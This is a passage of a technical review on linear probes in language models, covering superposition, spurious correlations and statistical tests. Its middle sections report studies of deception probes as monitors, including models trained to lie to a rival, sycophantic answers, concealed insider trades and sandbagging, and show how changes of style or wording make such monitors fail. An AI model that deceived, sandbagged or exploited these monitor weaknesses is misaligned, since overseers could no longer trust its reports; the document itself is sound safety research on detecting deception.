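| 128 | 71% | 286,000 |
| 920 | 94% | 65,000 |
| 4,096 | 99.9% | 690 |
| 10,000 | above 99.99% | 0.3 |

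At 4,096 dimensions, each probe is almost always right, but the full set of probes would falsely detect about 690 concepts in addition to the 100 that are present. With 455 active concepts, the separation would fall to 3, as in the two-cluster example, and each probe's accuracy would fall to 93.3%.

Even at 4,096 dimensions, some combinations of concepts would make the probe fail. The 100 concepts whose vectors overlap most with a given concept's vector would together produce interference of about 6, compared with a signal of 1. A randomly chosen test set would almost never contain such a combination, but concepts in real texts don't occur at random. Vompa notes that related concepts such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, so that each makes the other easier to detect. The probe would lack that help on a text about Christmas in July, and a test on ordinary texts would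 not show how much the probe depended on it.

Sarkar and Deka offer another explanation for their six concepts. A broad category such as French text draws on hundreds of finer features, and enough of the important ones may survive in a narrow student. This is plausible but untested, because they calculated how many features the student had lost and did not probe for individual ones. They also averaged each text's representations over all its tokens, which helps the probe because interference that varies between tokens partly cancels out, while a property of the whole text, such as its language, remains.

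### Whether accuracy collapses at a certain width

None of these experiments found a sharp width threshold for linear probes in a real network. The difference that Teo and colleagues saw around 2,000 dimensions comes from comparing unrelated models. In Sarkar and Deka's experiment, the students' imitation error fell smoothly with width, from 1.32 nats per token at 128 dimensions to 1.01, 0.73, 0.65 and 0.59 at 1,024. But all five students were narrower than the predicted critical width of 1,065, so the experiment could not have shown a change there. The formula for a single probe also predicts a gradual decline as width shrinks.

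In *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026) proved that accuracy can collapse suddenly in a different task. The task is to give items positions in space, called an embedding, so that their distances agree with comparisons of the form "item i is more similar to j than to k". For every D of at least 240, some sets of comparisons can be satisfied completely in D dimensions, but if the number of dimensions is below a certain constant fraction of D, no embedding can satisfy many more than half of them, which is what random positions achieve.

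The proof uses random comparisons. As with Cover's random labels, an embedding with too few adjustable numbers can't satisfy many more of them than chance would. Comparisons based on real similarities have more structure, and the theorem does not show that accuracy on them must collapse in the same way. Arvanitakis and colleagues ran experiments only on artificial data, where embeddings with about 5% of the true number of dimensions satisfied roughly 72% of the comparisons.

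The closest result from real networks comes from earlier studies, cited by Arvanitakis and colleagues, of six text encoders on 26 tasks. Removing a random half of the dimensions lowered performance by less than 10%, but performance fell quickly once about 90% were gone. The researchers removed the dimensions after training, so training could not rearrange the concepts in the remaining space. The 128-dimensional student of Pythia-410M, by contrast, learned its representation at an eighth of the original width, and all six concepts remained readable.

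## Why a probe fails when the data change

Training labels can fit more than one property of the input. If every deceptive text in a training set is also casual in style, a direction for casual style predicts the label just as a direction for deception does, and a probe will normally use both. When the two properties come apart in new data, its accuracy falls, even if the researcher had plenty of dimensions and examples. (New combinations of concepts can also break a probe through superposition, but here each property can have a direction to itself.)

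### Two directions that predict the same label

Suppose that honest and deceptive texts differ along two perpendicular directions. The class means lie 2 apart along the first, which encodes the concept of deception, and 3 apart along the second, which encodes style. As in the two-cluster example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

The most accurate probe for these data has a weight of 2 on the concept and 3 on style. The classes are √(2² + 3²) = √13 ≈ 3.6 apart along its weight vector, so its accuracy is Φ(1.80) = 96%. A probe that used only the concept would reach Φ(1) = 84%, so any method that maximises accuracy on the training source will also use style.

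Now change only the relation between style and label. Let s be the distance of each class mean from the midpoint along the style direction. It is 1.5 in training, and it is negative if the classes have swapped styles. The accuracy of the probe becomes

Φ((2 + 3s)/√13).

If all the new texts are in a neutral style, s is 0 and accuracy falls to 71%. If honest texts are now the casual ones, s is −1.5 and accuracy falls to 24%.

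| Style in the new data | Probe using both directions | Probe using the concept alone |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 96% | 84% |
| Neutral in every text | 71% | 84% |
| Casual or formal at random | 60% | 84% |
| Reversed | 24% | 84% |

In the random case, half the texts have the style that the probe associates with their class and half have the other style, so accuracy is the average of 96% and 24%. Overfitting to noise cannot, on average, push accuracy below 50%, but a shift can, as the last row shows.

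A shift can also make the old threshold unsuitable. Suppose every new text is casual. The probe still catches 96% of the deceptive texts, but it classifies only 24% of the honest ones correctly, because the casual style raises all the scores by the same amount. A new threshold would raise overall accuracy from 60% to 71%. The AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, is 0.78. When the styles are reversed, it is 0.16, because the probe usually scores honest texts higher than deceptive ones.

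### Why more examples of the same kind do not help

With more training examples, the probe's weight vector gets closer to the best direction for the training source, which is the wrong target here. The table applies the earlier difference-of-means formula to this example in 4,096 dimensions.

| Training examples | Same source | Neutral style | Reversed style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 81% | 61% | 37% |
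| 4,096 | 94% | 69% | 27% |
| 40,960 | 96% | 71% | 25% |

As training examples are added, the probe's held-out accuracy improves, but its accuracy on the reversed data falls because it learns the misleading relation more precisely.

Exceptions in the training data help. If 10% of the training texts have the style typical of the other class, a Fisher probe trained on unlimited examples gives style less weight, and its accuracy on reversed texts rises from 24% to 50%. Accuracy reaches 71% with 25% exceptions, and 84% when style is unrelated to the label in training.

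With too few training examples, a probe can memorise the cases where a misleading feature disagrees with the label. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, simulated 1,000 training examples in which the misleading feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and was five times as large as the genuine feature. When there were many noise dimensions, logistic regression used the misleading feature for most examples and fitted the exceptions with chance patterns in the noise. It could therefore reach perfect training accuracy without relying much on the genuine feature.

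### What the training data cannot reveal

If the concept and the style always coincide in the training data, no analysis of those data alone can determine which direction represents the concept and which represents the style. Suppose one researcher wants to detect deception and another wants to detect casual style. They collect the same texts, and because the deceptive texts are exactly the casual ones, they assign the same labels. Any procedure will therefore give them the same probe. When a new text has only one of the two properties, that probe will be wrong for one of the researchers.

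The argument applies to every check that uses only the training source, including held-out accuracy, margins, the spectral gap and a comparison of directions from fresh samples. Style separates the classes more widely than deception does, but this doesn't show which of them is the concept, because the concept could just as well have had the wider separation. To tell them apart, the researcher needs either examples in which style and deception differ or an outside assumption, such as that misleading features vary more.

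*ZIN* (2022) proves a related result for methods that look for features with a stable relation to the label. These methods usually need data divided into groups. If an algorithm has to find the groups, extra information that only re-encodes the labels, or each example's position in the dataset, is not enough to identify all the stable features.

Groups from genuinely different sources can solve the problem. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, model a misleading feature as the label times some strength, plus noise. If the strength is the same in every source, the stable direction is unidentifiable at any sample size. If it varies enough in every misleading direction, the number of examples needed from each source is proportional to

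k(d − k)/(Eγ²),

where k is the number of stable directions, E the number of sources and γ a measure of how much the strength differs between them. Doubling that difference cuts the required number of examples to a quarter.

The general version of their condition requires d − k + 1 sources to expose every possible misleading direction, which is 4,096 sources for a single concept in 4,096 dimensions. Far fewer can be enough if the misleading features occupy only a few directions. In the example with deception and style, two sources would be enough if style predicted the label more strongly in one than in the other.

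### Truth across several domains

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Levinstein and Herrmann found that early truth probes failed on simple negations of statements. Marks and Tegmark suggested that such probes might have learned features that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

Some truth probes do transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's probes with classifiers given only the wording of the statements. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the wording classifier scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish translations. The difference-of-means probes scored 96% in the smaller of two LLaMA-2 models and 99% in the larger one, so surface wording cannot explain their accuracy.

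Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer more widely, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model from Meta. They used five types of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and judgements about ethical behaviour. They also built two datasets of lies:

- In the sycophantic dataset, the model changes its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise.
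- In the expectation-inverted dataset, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then violates the user's expectation, so it counts as the lie.

Within each domain, the probes had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any one of the five types of statement also worked on the other four. They transferred to some of the existing tests of deception but not others, and on the two new datasets of lies their AUROC was only about 0.55.

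A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data and tested on the five ordinary types had an AUROC of about 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Its training labels marked true statements as lies, so a probe that partly used factual truth would rank ordinary statements backwards, as in the reversed row of the calculation above. Inverting the probe's scores would give an AUROC of about 0.72, so the probe had found something related to truth, but with the wrong sign.

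When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it performed about as well in each domain as the best single-domain probe. A single direction therefore works across all of them, although training on one domain often fails to find it. But the test examples came from the same domains as the training examples, so this result does not show that the combined probe would detect a new kind of lie.

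They also found directions that work in only one domain. After removing several general truth directions from the activations, they trained new probes on one domain at a time. Many of these probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in others. A probe trained on a single domain can mix general and domain-specific directions, and its held-out accuracy does not measure how much it relies on each.

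To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the weight vectors w_A and w_B of probes trained on two datasets, using

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. It predicted AUROC after transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine did much worse (R² = 0.56). In the example with deception and style, the cosine between the two-direction probe and the concept-only probe is always 0.55. The correlation between their scores is 0.81 on data like the training set and −0.08 when the styles are reversed.

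The measure is less useful for predicting a failure, because it requires training one of the two probes on the target domain. A researcher with enough labeled data to do that could test the old probe on it instead.

Transfer also varies between models and tasks. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. On new question sets, the probes for a Llama model beat always guessing the more common outcome by 15.2 percentage points, compared with 18.9 on the original sets. The probes for a Gemma model did worse than that baseline on average. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained hallucination detectors on one collection of texts and tested them on another. They scored 0.84–0.94 on question answering but only 0.64–0.70 on summaries, even though their training data included summaries.

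### Deception probes and changes of style

To build a deception probe, researchers often tell a model to be honest in one prompt and deceptive in another, then train the probe to distinguish the activations. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, applied this method to four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The probes read the last token of the models' answers to factual questions. Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot, a child and a formal academic.

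| Model size (parameters) | AUROC on ordinary answers | Average AUROC across eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.485 |

Kumar suggests that larger models follow the style instructions more closely, which removes the stylistic differences that the probes had used. This would explain the decline that starts at 4 billion parameters.

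To see whether the failure was permanent, Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data had caused the collapse.

For the largest model, "from chance to 0.983" overstates the effect of varied training data. Kumar also changed the layer for the new experiment, from 27 to 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without any extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four unseen styles. Varied training therefore added 0.062, and the rest of the recovery from 0.485 came with the change of layer. The gain from varied training was almost the same at 4 billion parameters, where the score rose from 0.916 to 0.979.

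It is also unclear whether these probes detect lying. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may not have lied, because it gave the correct answer despite its instructions. The probes scored these examples as highly as successful lies. As Kumar acknowledges, the probes appear to detect the deceptive prompt, which is present in every training example labelled deceptive and absent from all the others. Varying the style removes the correlation between style and label, but the prompt still matches the label.

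The same probes transferred poorly to other kinds of deception. In the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, a benchmark of cases where a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. This is far enough below 0.5, the level expected by chance, to suggest that the probe's signal was reversed rather than absent.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of "honest" and "deceptive" instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of statements. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. Rewording the instructions evidently changes the contrast they produce.

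### When truth coincides with the expected answer

The training data for a deception monitor usually include many examples of a model behaving well and few or none of it lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) shows why training a truth probe only on good behaviour is risky.

In the experiment, a system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial, so a probe cannot find the bit by predicting the model's letter.

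On ally trials, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so training a probe to predict either one uses the same labels and produces the same probe. On rival trials the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma 2 9B with rewards for playing the game, until it lied on every rival trial tested. A truth probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs, so its AUROC as a detector of the expected answer was 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 for truth on the same rival activations.

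The second probe shows that the model still represented the bit. From the 0.006 alone, a reader might conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it. In four of the reward-trained models, the cosine between the two probes' directions at the final layer was 0.53–0.59, so the second probe was not just the first with its sign reversed.

The coincidence makes a reversal possible but not inevitable. Two other models learned to give rivals the same bit every time, regardless of the truth. In those models, probes trained on ally trials still predicted the truth on rival trials, with scores of 0.815 and 0.969.

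In another experiment, Jayabahu changed only the instructions given to Llama-3.1-8B. On one version of the prompt, a probe trained on that version and a probe trained on a different version both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. But on the same rival trials, the probe trained on that version scored 0.080 and the other scored 0.986, a difference that validation on good behaviour could not have revealed.

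The game isolates the problem unusually well, but some of its results may not carry over to other settings. The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels does not fully explain its advantage. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy of it. When one Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe still recovered it perfectly, but only in later layers. That model also lied to rivals only part of the time.

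Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a similar coincidence in more natural tasks, where correct answers are usually also the ones that the model judges to be correct. To separate the two, Lu collected correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. The answers came from mathematics problems and questions about film actors, and the probes read the activations before the model was asked for its judgement.

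Lu trained difference-of-means probes on correctness in one subject and tested them in the other on answers the model had misjudged. In all eight comparisons, across four models, the probes tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected. The probes transferred to the new subject mostly by tracking the model's own judgement, so their transfer does not establish a general direction for correctness. The test used only confident judgements on questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so it does not show how often judgement and correctness conflict in ordinary use.

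### An absent concept or a missed one

When a probe fails on new data, its direction may be wrong, or the representation may not contain the concept in a linearly readable form. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) warns against inferring from a failed transfer that the concept is not linearly readable. To test whether it is, one can train a new probe on labelled examples from the new data, using the same activations.

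Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe to detect deception in role-playing scenarios, then applied it to cases in which a model conceals an insider trade in a report, confirms the lie when questioned, or deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging). They then trained new probes on each of these tasks, restricted to the top 100 principal components of the role-playing data.

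| New task | Original probe | Probe trained on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The components of the original data therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers in every task, but the original probe had missed much of it. Natarajan and colleagues found an even larger difference. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception scored at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets, while a standard probe trained on instructions averaged 0.689 across all ten.

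A high score after retraining shows that a linear probe can read the new labels from the network's activations. The new dataset may also contain a shortcut, however, so researchers need a further test to show that the old and new probes detect the same concept. A low score can occur even when the network encodes the concept, because the researcher may have too few examples or the concept may be encoded nonlinearly, in a form no linear probe can read.

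### How the remedies compare

Training on varied data is the best-supported remedy. It addresses the cause by including examples in which the concept and the confound differ, and it has worked in several experiments with different models. Kumar's test on unseen styles is more informative than the combined training by Ying and colleagues, because Kumar's probe had no training examples in those styles. Ying and colleagues also cite a study by Liu and others in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while those trained on more than 40 datasets transferred reliably.

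The training data have to vary in the property that will differ when the probe is used. More writing styles would not have helped Jayabahu's probe, which needed examples of the model lying to a rival. A company that has never caught its model lying may have no such examples. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

Someone who knows which kind of deception to expect could train a probe for it. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompts for 16 kinds, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. On one part of MASK, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. But they picked the probe for each dataset after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is an optimistic estimate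 of what a researcher could achieve without seeing those results.

Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and it needs no extra labels. The rescaling removes the advantage that regularisation gives to high-variance features because they need only small weights.

Holstege and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. The lowest accuracy across the combinations of bird and background rose by 13.5 percentage points. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are the misleading feature, they found no significant gain.

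The method thus assumes that misleading features vary more than genuine ones. It would not help in the two-direction example with unlimited data, because whitening leaves the best weights unchanged. Holstege and colleagues also had to use a shrinkage estimate of the covariance to avoid the instability that affects Fisher probes near n = d.

Yoo and Skapars tried to choose a better subspace instead. Using labelled examples from the new task, they found sets of about 8 to 15 components on which a probe trained only on role-playing data did nearly as well as one trained on the new task. The role-playing probe reached an AUROC of 0.929 on insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. Taking the same number of components in order of variance gave much worse results on both tasks, so the gain depended on which components they kept, not just on having fewer.

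This search shows that a transferable subspace exists, but it requires labels for the new task, and a researcher who had those could train on them directly. Yoo and Skapars also tested a version without those labels. They showed a language model the texts with the highest and lowest values on each component and asked it to rate how well the contrast would generalise. Keeping the 19 components with the best ratings raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on insider-trading reports, which is 78% of the improvement from the search. On sandbagging, AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.662, only 25% of the improvement from the search. The evidence comes from one model and one training dataset.

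Studies of projection also need to compare against a well-tuned probe. In *Grounding Probes*, keeping 512 components seemed to improve hallucination detection greatly when regularisation was left at its default strength. After tuning, the probe on all the activations was slightly better for every model except the smallest. That experiment measured accuracy on the original source, but an untuned baseline could exaggerate a gain in transfer in the same way.

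In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) took the subspace from a separate set of responses. They asked Llama 3.2-3B to answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a "spin doctor", and as honest ones, such as a "fact checker". They averaged the activations for each character and found the principal components of these averages. A probe then used only a text's positions along the top three components. They built similar coordinates for sycophancy and a combined set for both behaviours.

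Across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, these probes transferred better than probes on the raw activations for most pairs of training and test sets. They sometimes did worse when both sets came from the same source, which would be consistent with the three components leaving out useful cues specific to that source. Results for an 8-billion-parameter model were broadly similar.

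This is promising because the coordinates require no labelled examples of the new task, but the evidence is weaker than for varied training data. Six of the ten test sets had 40 examples or fewer, and at that size an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08. All the probes used the software's default regularisation, so tuning might have narrowed the difference. The coordinates also depend on the choice of characters. Most of the deceptive characters mislead by withholding or arranging facts, and if a model lies in some other way, its activations may change in a direction that the coordinates don't capture.

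## How to test which regime a probe is in

Each cause of failure has different signs, and a researcher can check for most of them without collecting new data. It helps to start with the easiest tests, because a flawed test set or a lucky choice of layer can produce a high score by itself, and the later tests rely on that score.

### The test set

If a probe's true accuracy is p, its accuracy on n_test independent examples has a standard error of

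√(p(1 − p)/n_test).

At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin is about 8 points with 50 test examples, 4 points with 200 and 2 points with 1,000.

Related examples carry less information than independent ones. If they come in groups of k, and errors within a group have correlation ρ, the test set is only as informative as n_test/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent examples. With a correlation of 0.5, 200 answers to 50 questions are equivalent to 80 independent answers, which widens the margin of error from 4 points to nearly 7. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) probes networks trained on recordings of electrical brain activity. One of its test sets consists of 159 five-second windows cut from recordings of only four people, so it estimates accuracy on new patients less precisely than 159 independent examples would.

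Related examples distort a probe's measured accuracy more when they fall on both sides of the train-test split. If they share a label, the probe can score well by recognising the person or the text. If they have opposite labels, accuracy can drop below chance. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair included a passage that contradicted what the language model had learned in training, and the other included a passage that did not. When a random split separated the pairs, held-out accuracy at one layer was 24%, because a test example's near-copy in the training set had the opposite label. Keeping the pairs together raised accuracy to 56%.

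The test compares a probe's score on a random split with its score on a split that keeps related items together. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, recommend the difference between the two scores as a measure of leakage. They probed language models for social attributes such as gender, using sentences built from templates. Random splits raised AUROC by at most 0.011, which they attribute to having used every template with both labels. Texts from ordinary sources may leak far more. The comparison detects leakage only through the relations that the researcher used to form the groups. If one news story appears under two headlines and the researcher groups by headline, both splits leak.

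Repeating cross-validation with new random splits reuses the same data, so the repeats are not independent. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise, with five repeats. Treating the repeats as independent gave false detections in 22–37% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. The cross-validated AUROC also varied 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as the standard formula predicts, because the folds share training examples. They now widen their margin by a factor of 1.4.

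### The best of many layers

Even when the labels are meaningless, the best of many layers scores above chance. With 40 independent layers and balanced test examples, the best layer's accuracy would average about 58% on 200 examples and about 53% on 1,000. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the best layer usually exceeds chance by less than this. In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes trained on random labels for 1,000 examples never exceeded 53% at any layer of three vision-language models.

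Choosing the best layer on the test set can inflate the reported score even when the signal is real. Jeon and colleagues compared the layer with the best test score to the layer with the best validation score. Choosing on the test set raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it also changed whether the chosen layer beat the network's output layer. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) chose the layer for each test fold using the other folds and found an inflation of only 0.001 to 0.019.

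The remedy is to choose the layer using data that are not used to compute the final score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses cross-validation within the training set, keeps paired examples in the same fold, and takes the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. If the best layer changes whenever the researcher resamples the data, its position is not a reliable finding. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes meant to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Resampling the test items moved the best layer across 26% of the network's depth in the median case and 83% in the worst.

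A score chosen as the best over layers also needs a baseline chosen the same way. In an earlier study that Noël reanalysed, the published score was the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Noël made meaningless directions by randomly swapping the two prompts in each training pair, then scored them in the same way. Across four models and two prompt formats, these directions reached 70–116% of the published scores.

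Random directions are another baseline that takes little compute, and they are especially useful when a probe moves to a new task. Yen applied the probe for contradictory passages to 170 claims that a model had extracted from altered biographies. The probe had to separate claims that copied a false date from claims in which the model had restored the true one. Its AUROC at the last layer was 0.98, but the middle 95% of random directions scored from 0.09 to 0.91 on the same claims. If the scores were unrelated to the labels, that range would be about 0.41 to 0.59. The range is probably wider because the two kinds of claim differ along many directions, so almost any direction partly separates them. After Yen corrected for testing 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and that result depended on how Yen drew the directions.

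None of these baselines, including shuffled labels, rules out a shortcut in the data.

### Accuracy against the number of examples

The next test is to train the probe on random subsets of different sizes and plot held-out accuracy against the training set size, n. The test set should stay the same, and repeating the test with several subsets of each size shows how much accuracy varies with which examples are drawn. If accuracy is still rising at the largest n, the probe has too few training examples. A flat curve suggests that the probe is near its maximum accuracy or that the regularization penalty is too strong. A dip suggests that the probe is inverting a badly estimated covariance matrix.

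The dip is easy to miss on a coarse grid of training-set sizes. For the two clusters in 4,096 dimensions, an unregularised Fisher probe trained on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples would be 78%, 78%, 71% and 86% accurate, but at 4,096 examples its accuracy would be 50%. The grid should therefore include n = d and several values within 10–20% of it. A researcher with only 500 examples can't reach n = 4,096, but can make n = d by training on 500 randomly chosen dimensions of the activations. An unregularised Fisher probe would fall to chance there too, which would reveal the method's vulnerability before the dataset approaches 4,096 examples.

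Plotting the curve at several strengths of regularisation helps to separate the effect of the method from that of the data. If a small ridge penalty removes a dip, the dip comes from the inversion. The penalty also affects how quickly a probe seems to improve with more data. With their usual penalty, Hai and Li found that ten times as many examples reduced the gap between training and held-out AUROC by only about a fifth, because the probe kept fitting its training data almost perfectly. With a penalty 100 times stronger, the gap fell by about half.

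A probe's accuracy can rise smoothly with n even when the probe is learning the wrong property. In the example with deception and style, accuracy on the original source rose with n while accuracy on texts with reversed styles fell.

### Directions from two halves of the data

You can test whether a direction is repeatable by splitting the examples into two halves with no texts in common, fitting the same kind of probe to each, and computing the cosine between the two weight vectors.

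The expected value is easy to work out for a difference-of-means probe when the noise is the same in every direction. With all n examples, the error in the weight vector has squared length 4r. A half has half as many examples, so its error has squared length 8r. The errors of the two halves are unrelated, and in thousands of dimensions they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true line between the class means. The halves therefore share only the true difference, of length m, and

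cosine between halves ≈ m²/(m² + 8r).

Each half's own cosine with the true direction is the square root of this value. If C is the cosine between halves, the cosine of the full probe with the true direction is

√(2C/(1 + C)).

For the two clusters, this gives the following results.

| Examples n | Cosine between halves | Each half with the true direction | Full probe with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
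| 400 | 0.10 | 0.31 (72°) | 0.42 (65°) |
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.72 (44°) | 0.83 (34°) |
| 40,000 | 0.92 | 0.96 (17°) | 0.98 (12°) |

The directions from the two halves at n = 400 have a cosine of 0.10. Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016 in absolute value, so these two clearly have something in common, though each is mostly noise.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained ten logistic-regression probes on separate sets of 500 examples, and described them as diverse because the cosines between them were low. Probes of this kind detected toxic outputs with an AUROC of 0.957 in one test of a fine-tuned model. Accurate detection therefore doesn't show that a single probe's direction is a good estimate of "the toxicity direction".

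The halves can also give a less biased estimate of class separation. With 400 examples from the two clusters, the estimated means are about 7.1 apart, although the true distance is 3, because noise lengthens the difference vector. The dot product of the two halves' difference vectors averages m² = 9, since their unrelated errors cancel on average. Hai and Li use a version that also corrects for uneven noise. In a test with 300 examples, 768 dimensions and no true separation, the ordinary estimate was 3.24 and theirs was 0.50.

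Comparing probes trained on two halves of the data can mislead if the method fails at that smaller size. An unregularised Fisher probe trained on 8,192 examples from the two clusters is 83% accurate, but the method fails at 4,096, the size of each half. The two half-data probes would then disagree completely about a direction that the full probe estimates much better. Plotting agreement against the number of training examples, as with accuracy, keeps one unlucky size from distorting the conclusion.

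The other complication is uneven noise. Ying and colleagues report that their data varied mainly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. When two probes' weights differ on the remaining dimensions, their ordinary cosine falls but their scores hardly change. The covariance-weighted cosine, which Ying and colleagues used to predict transfer, ignores most of this difference. In their simulations it always explained at least 95% of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%. The weighted cosine is more informative for a detector, but the ordinary cosine still matters for interpreting the direction or adding it to a network's activations. If the probe uses only leading principal components, the same two halves also provide an estimate of the error to compare with the spectral gap.

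### Why the halves can agree on a confound

Both halves come from the same source, so they contain the same confounds. In the example with deception and style, the classes are √13 apart along the direction that combines the two. With 40,960 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between the directions fitted on the two halves is about 0.94, but the cosine between the combined direction and the deception direction is only 0.55. More data would make the two fitted directions agree more closely, but would not move either one closer to the deception direction.

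Noël found an extreme case in real models. For each of ten models, Noël built 36 directions, one for each pairing of six ways of telling the model that it was being evaluated with six ways of suggesting ordinary use. The task text stayed the same throughout. Directions built from the same pair of wordings on separate halves of the tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. Only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings.

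Repeating the split over tasks could not have revealed this, because the tasks were not the source of the variation. The halves have to differ in whatever might carry the signal, such as the wording, the author or the topic. An easy warning sign to check is whether a classifier can predict the label well from the words alone. In Noël's test data, word counts did so with an AUROC of 0.993. A researcher can then test the probe on a held-out domain, which takes more work but checks the problem directly.

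### Concept vectors and the scores built on them

The squared error of a difference-of-means probe is inversely proportional to the number of examples. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) show that the same rate holds for regularised logistic regression and support vector machines. A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a linear classifier that separates examples of a concept, such as striped objects, from random examples. With the concept examples fixed and N random ones, the sum of the variances of the vector's entries falls like 1/N for all three methods. Their experiments with images, tables, text and image-text combinations roughly followed this pattern for N between 10 and 300.

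The result covers only the variation caused by drawing different random examples. Suppose a researcher reuses the same 50 concept examples in every run, with unlimited random ones and the same noise and separation as in the two-cluster example. The runs would give almost the same vector, but the noise in the mean of the 50 concept examples would leave it 72 degrees from the true direction. A test of repeatability therefore has to draw new concept examples too. The variance also depends on the vector's length, so a stronger penalty can lower the variance just by shrinking the weights, while the cosine does not depend on length.

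Scores calculated from a stable concept vector can still be unstable. In a method called TCAV, researchers take images of a class, such as zebras, and check whether moving each image's activations slightly along the concept vector raises the network's score for that class. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it does. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew.

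This happens because TCAV counts only the sign of each effect. If an image's true effect is exactly zero, noise in the vector makes the sign equally likely to be positive or negative at every N. All the images share one vector, so their signs can flip together between runs. If a fifth of the images had no true effect and always flipped together, each flip would change the TCAV score by 0.2. The sign of a small nonzero effect does settle as N grows. If the effect is one standard error from zero at N = 100, its sign is wrong 16% of the time, but at N = 1,000 it is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

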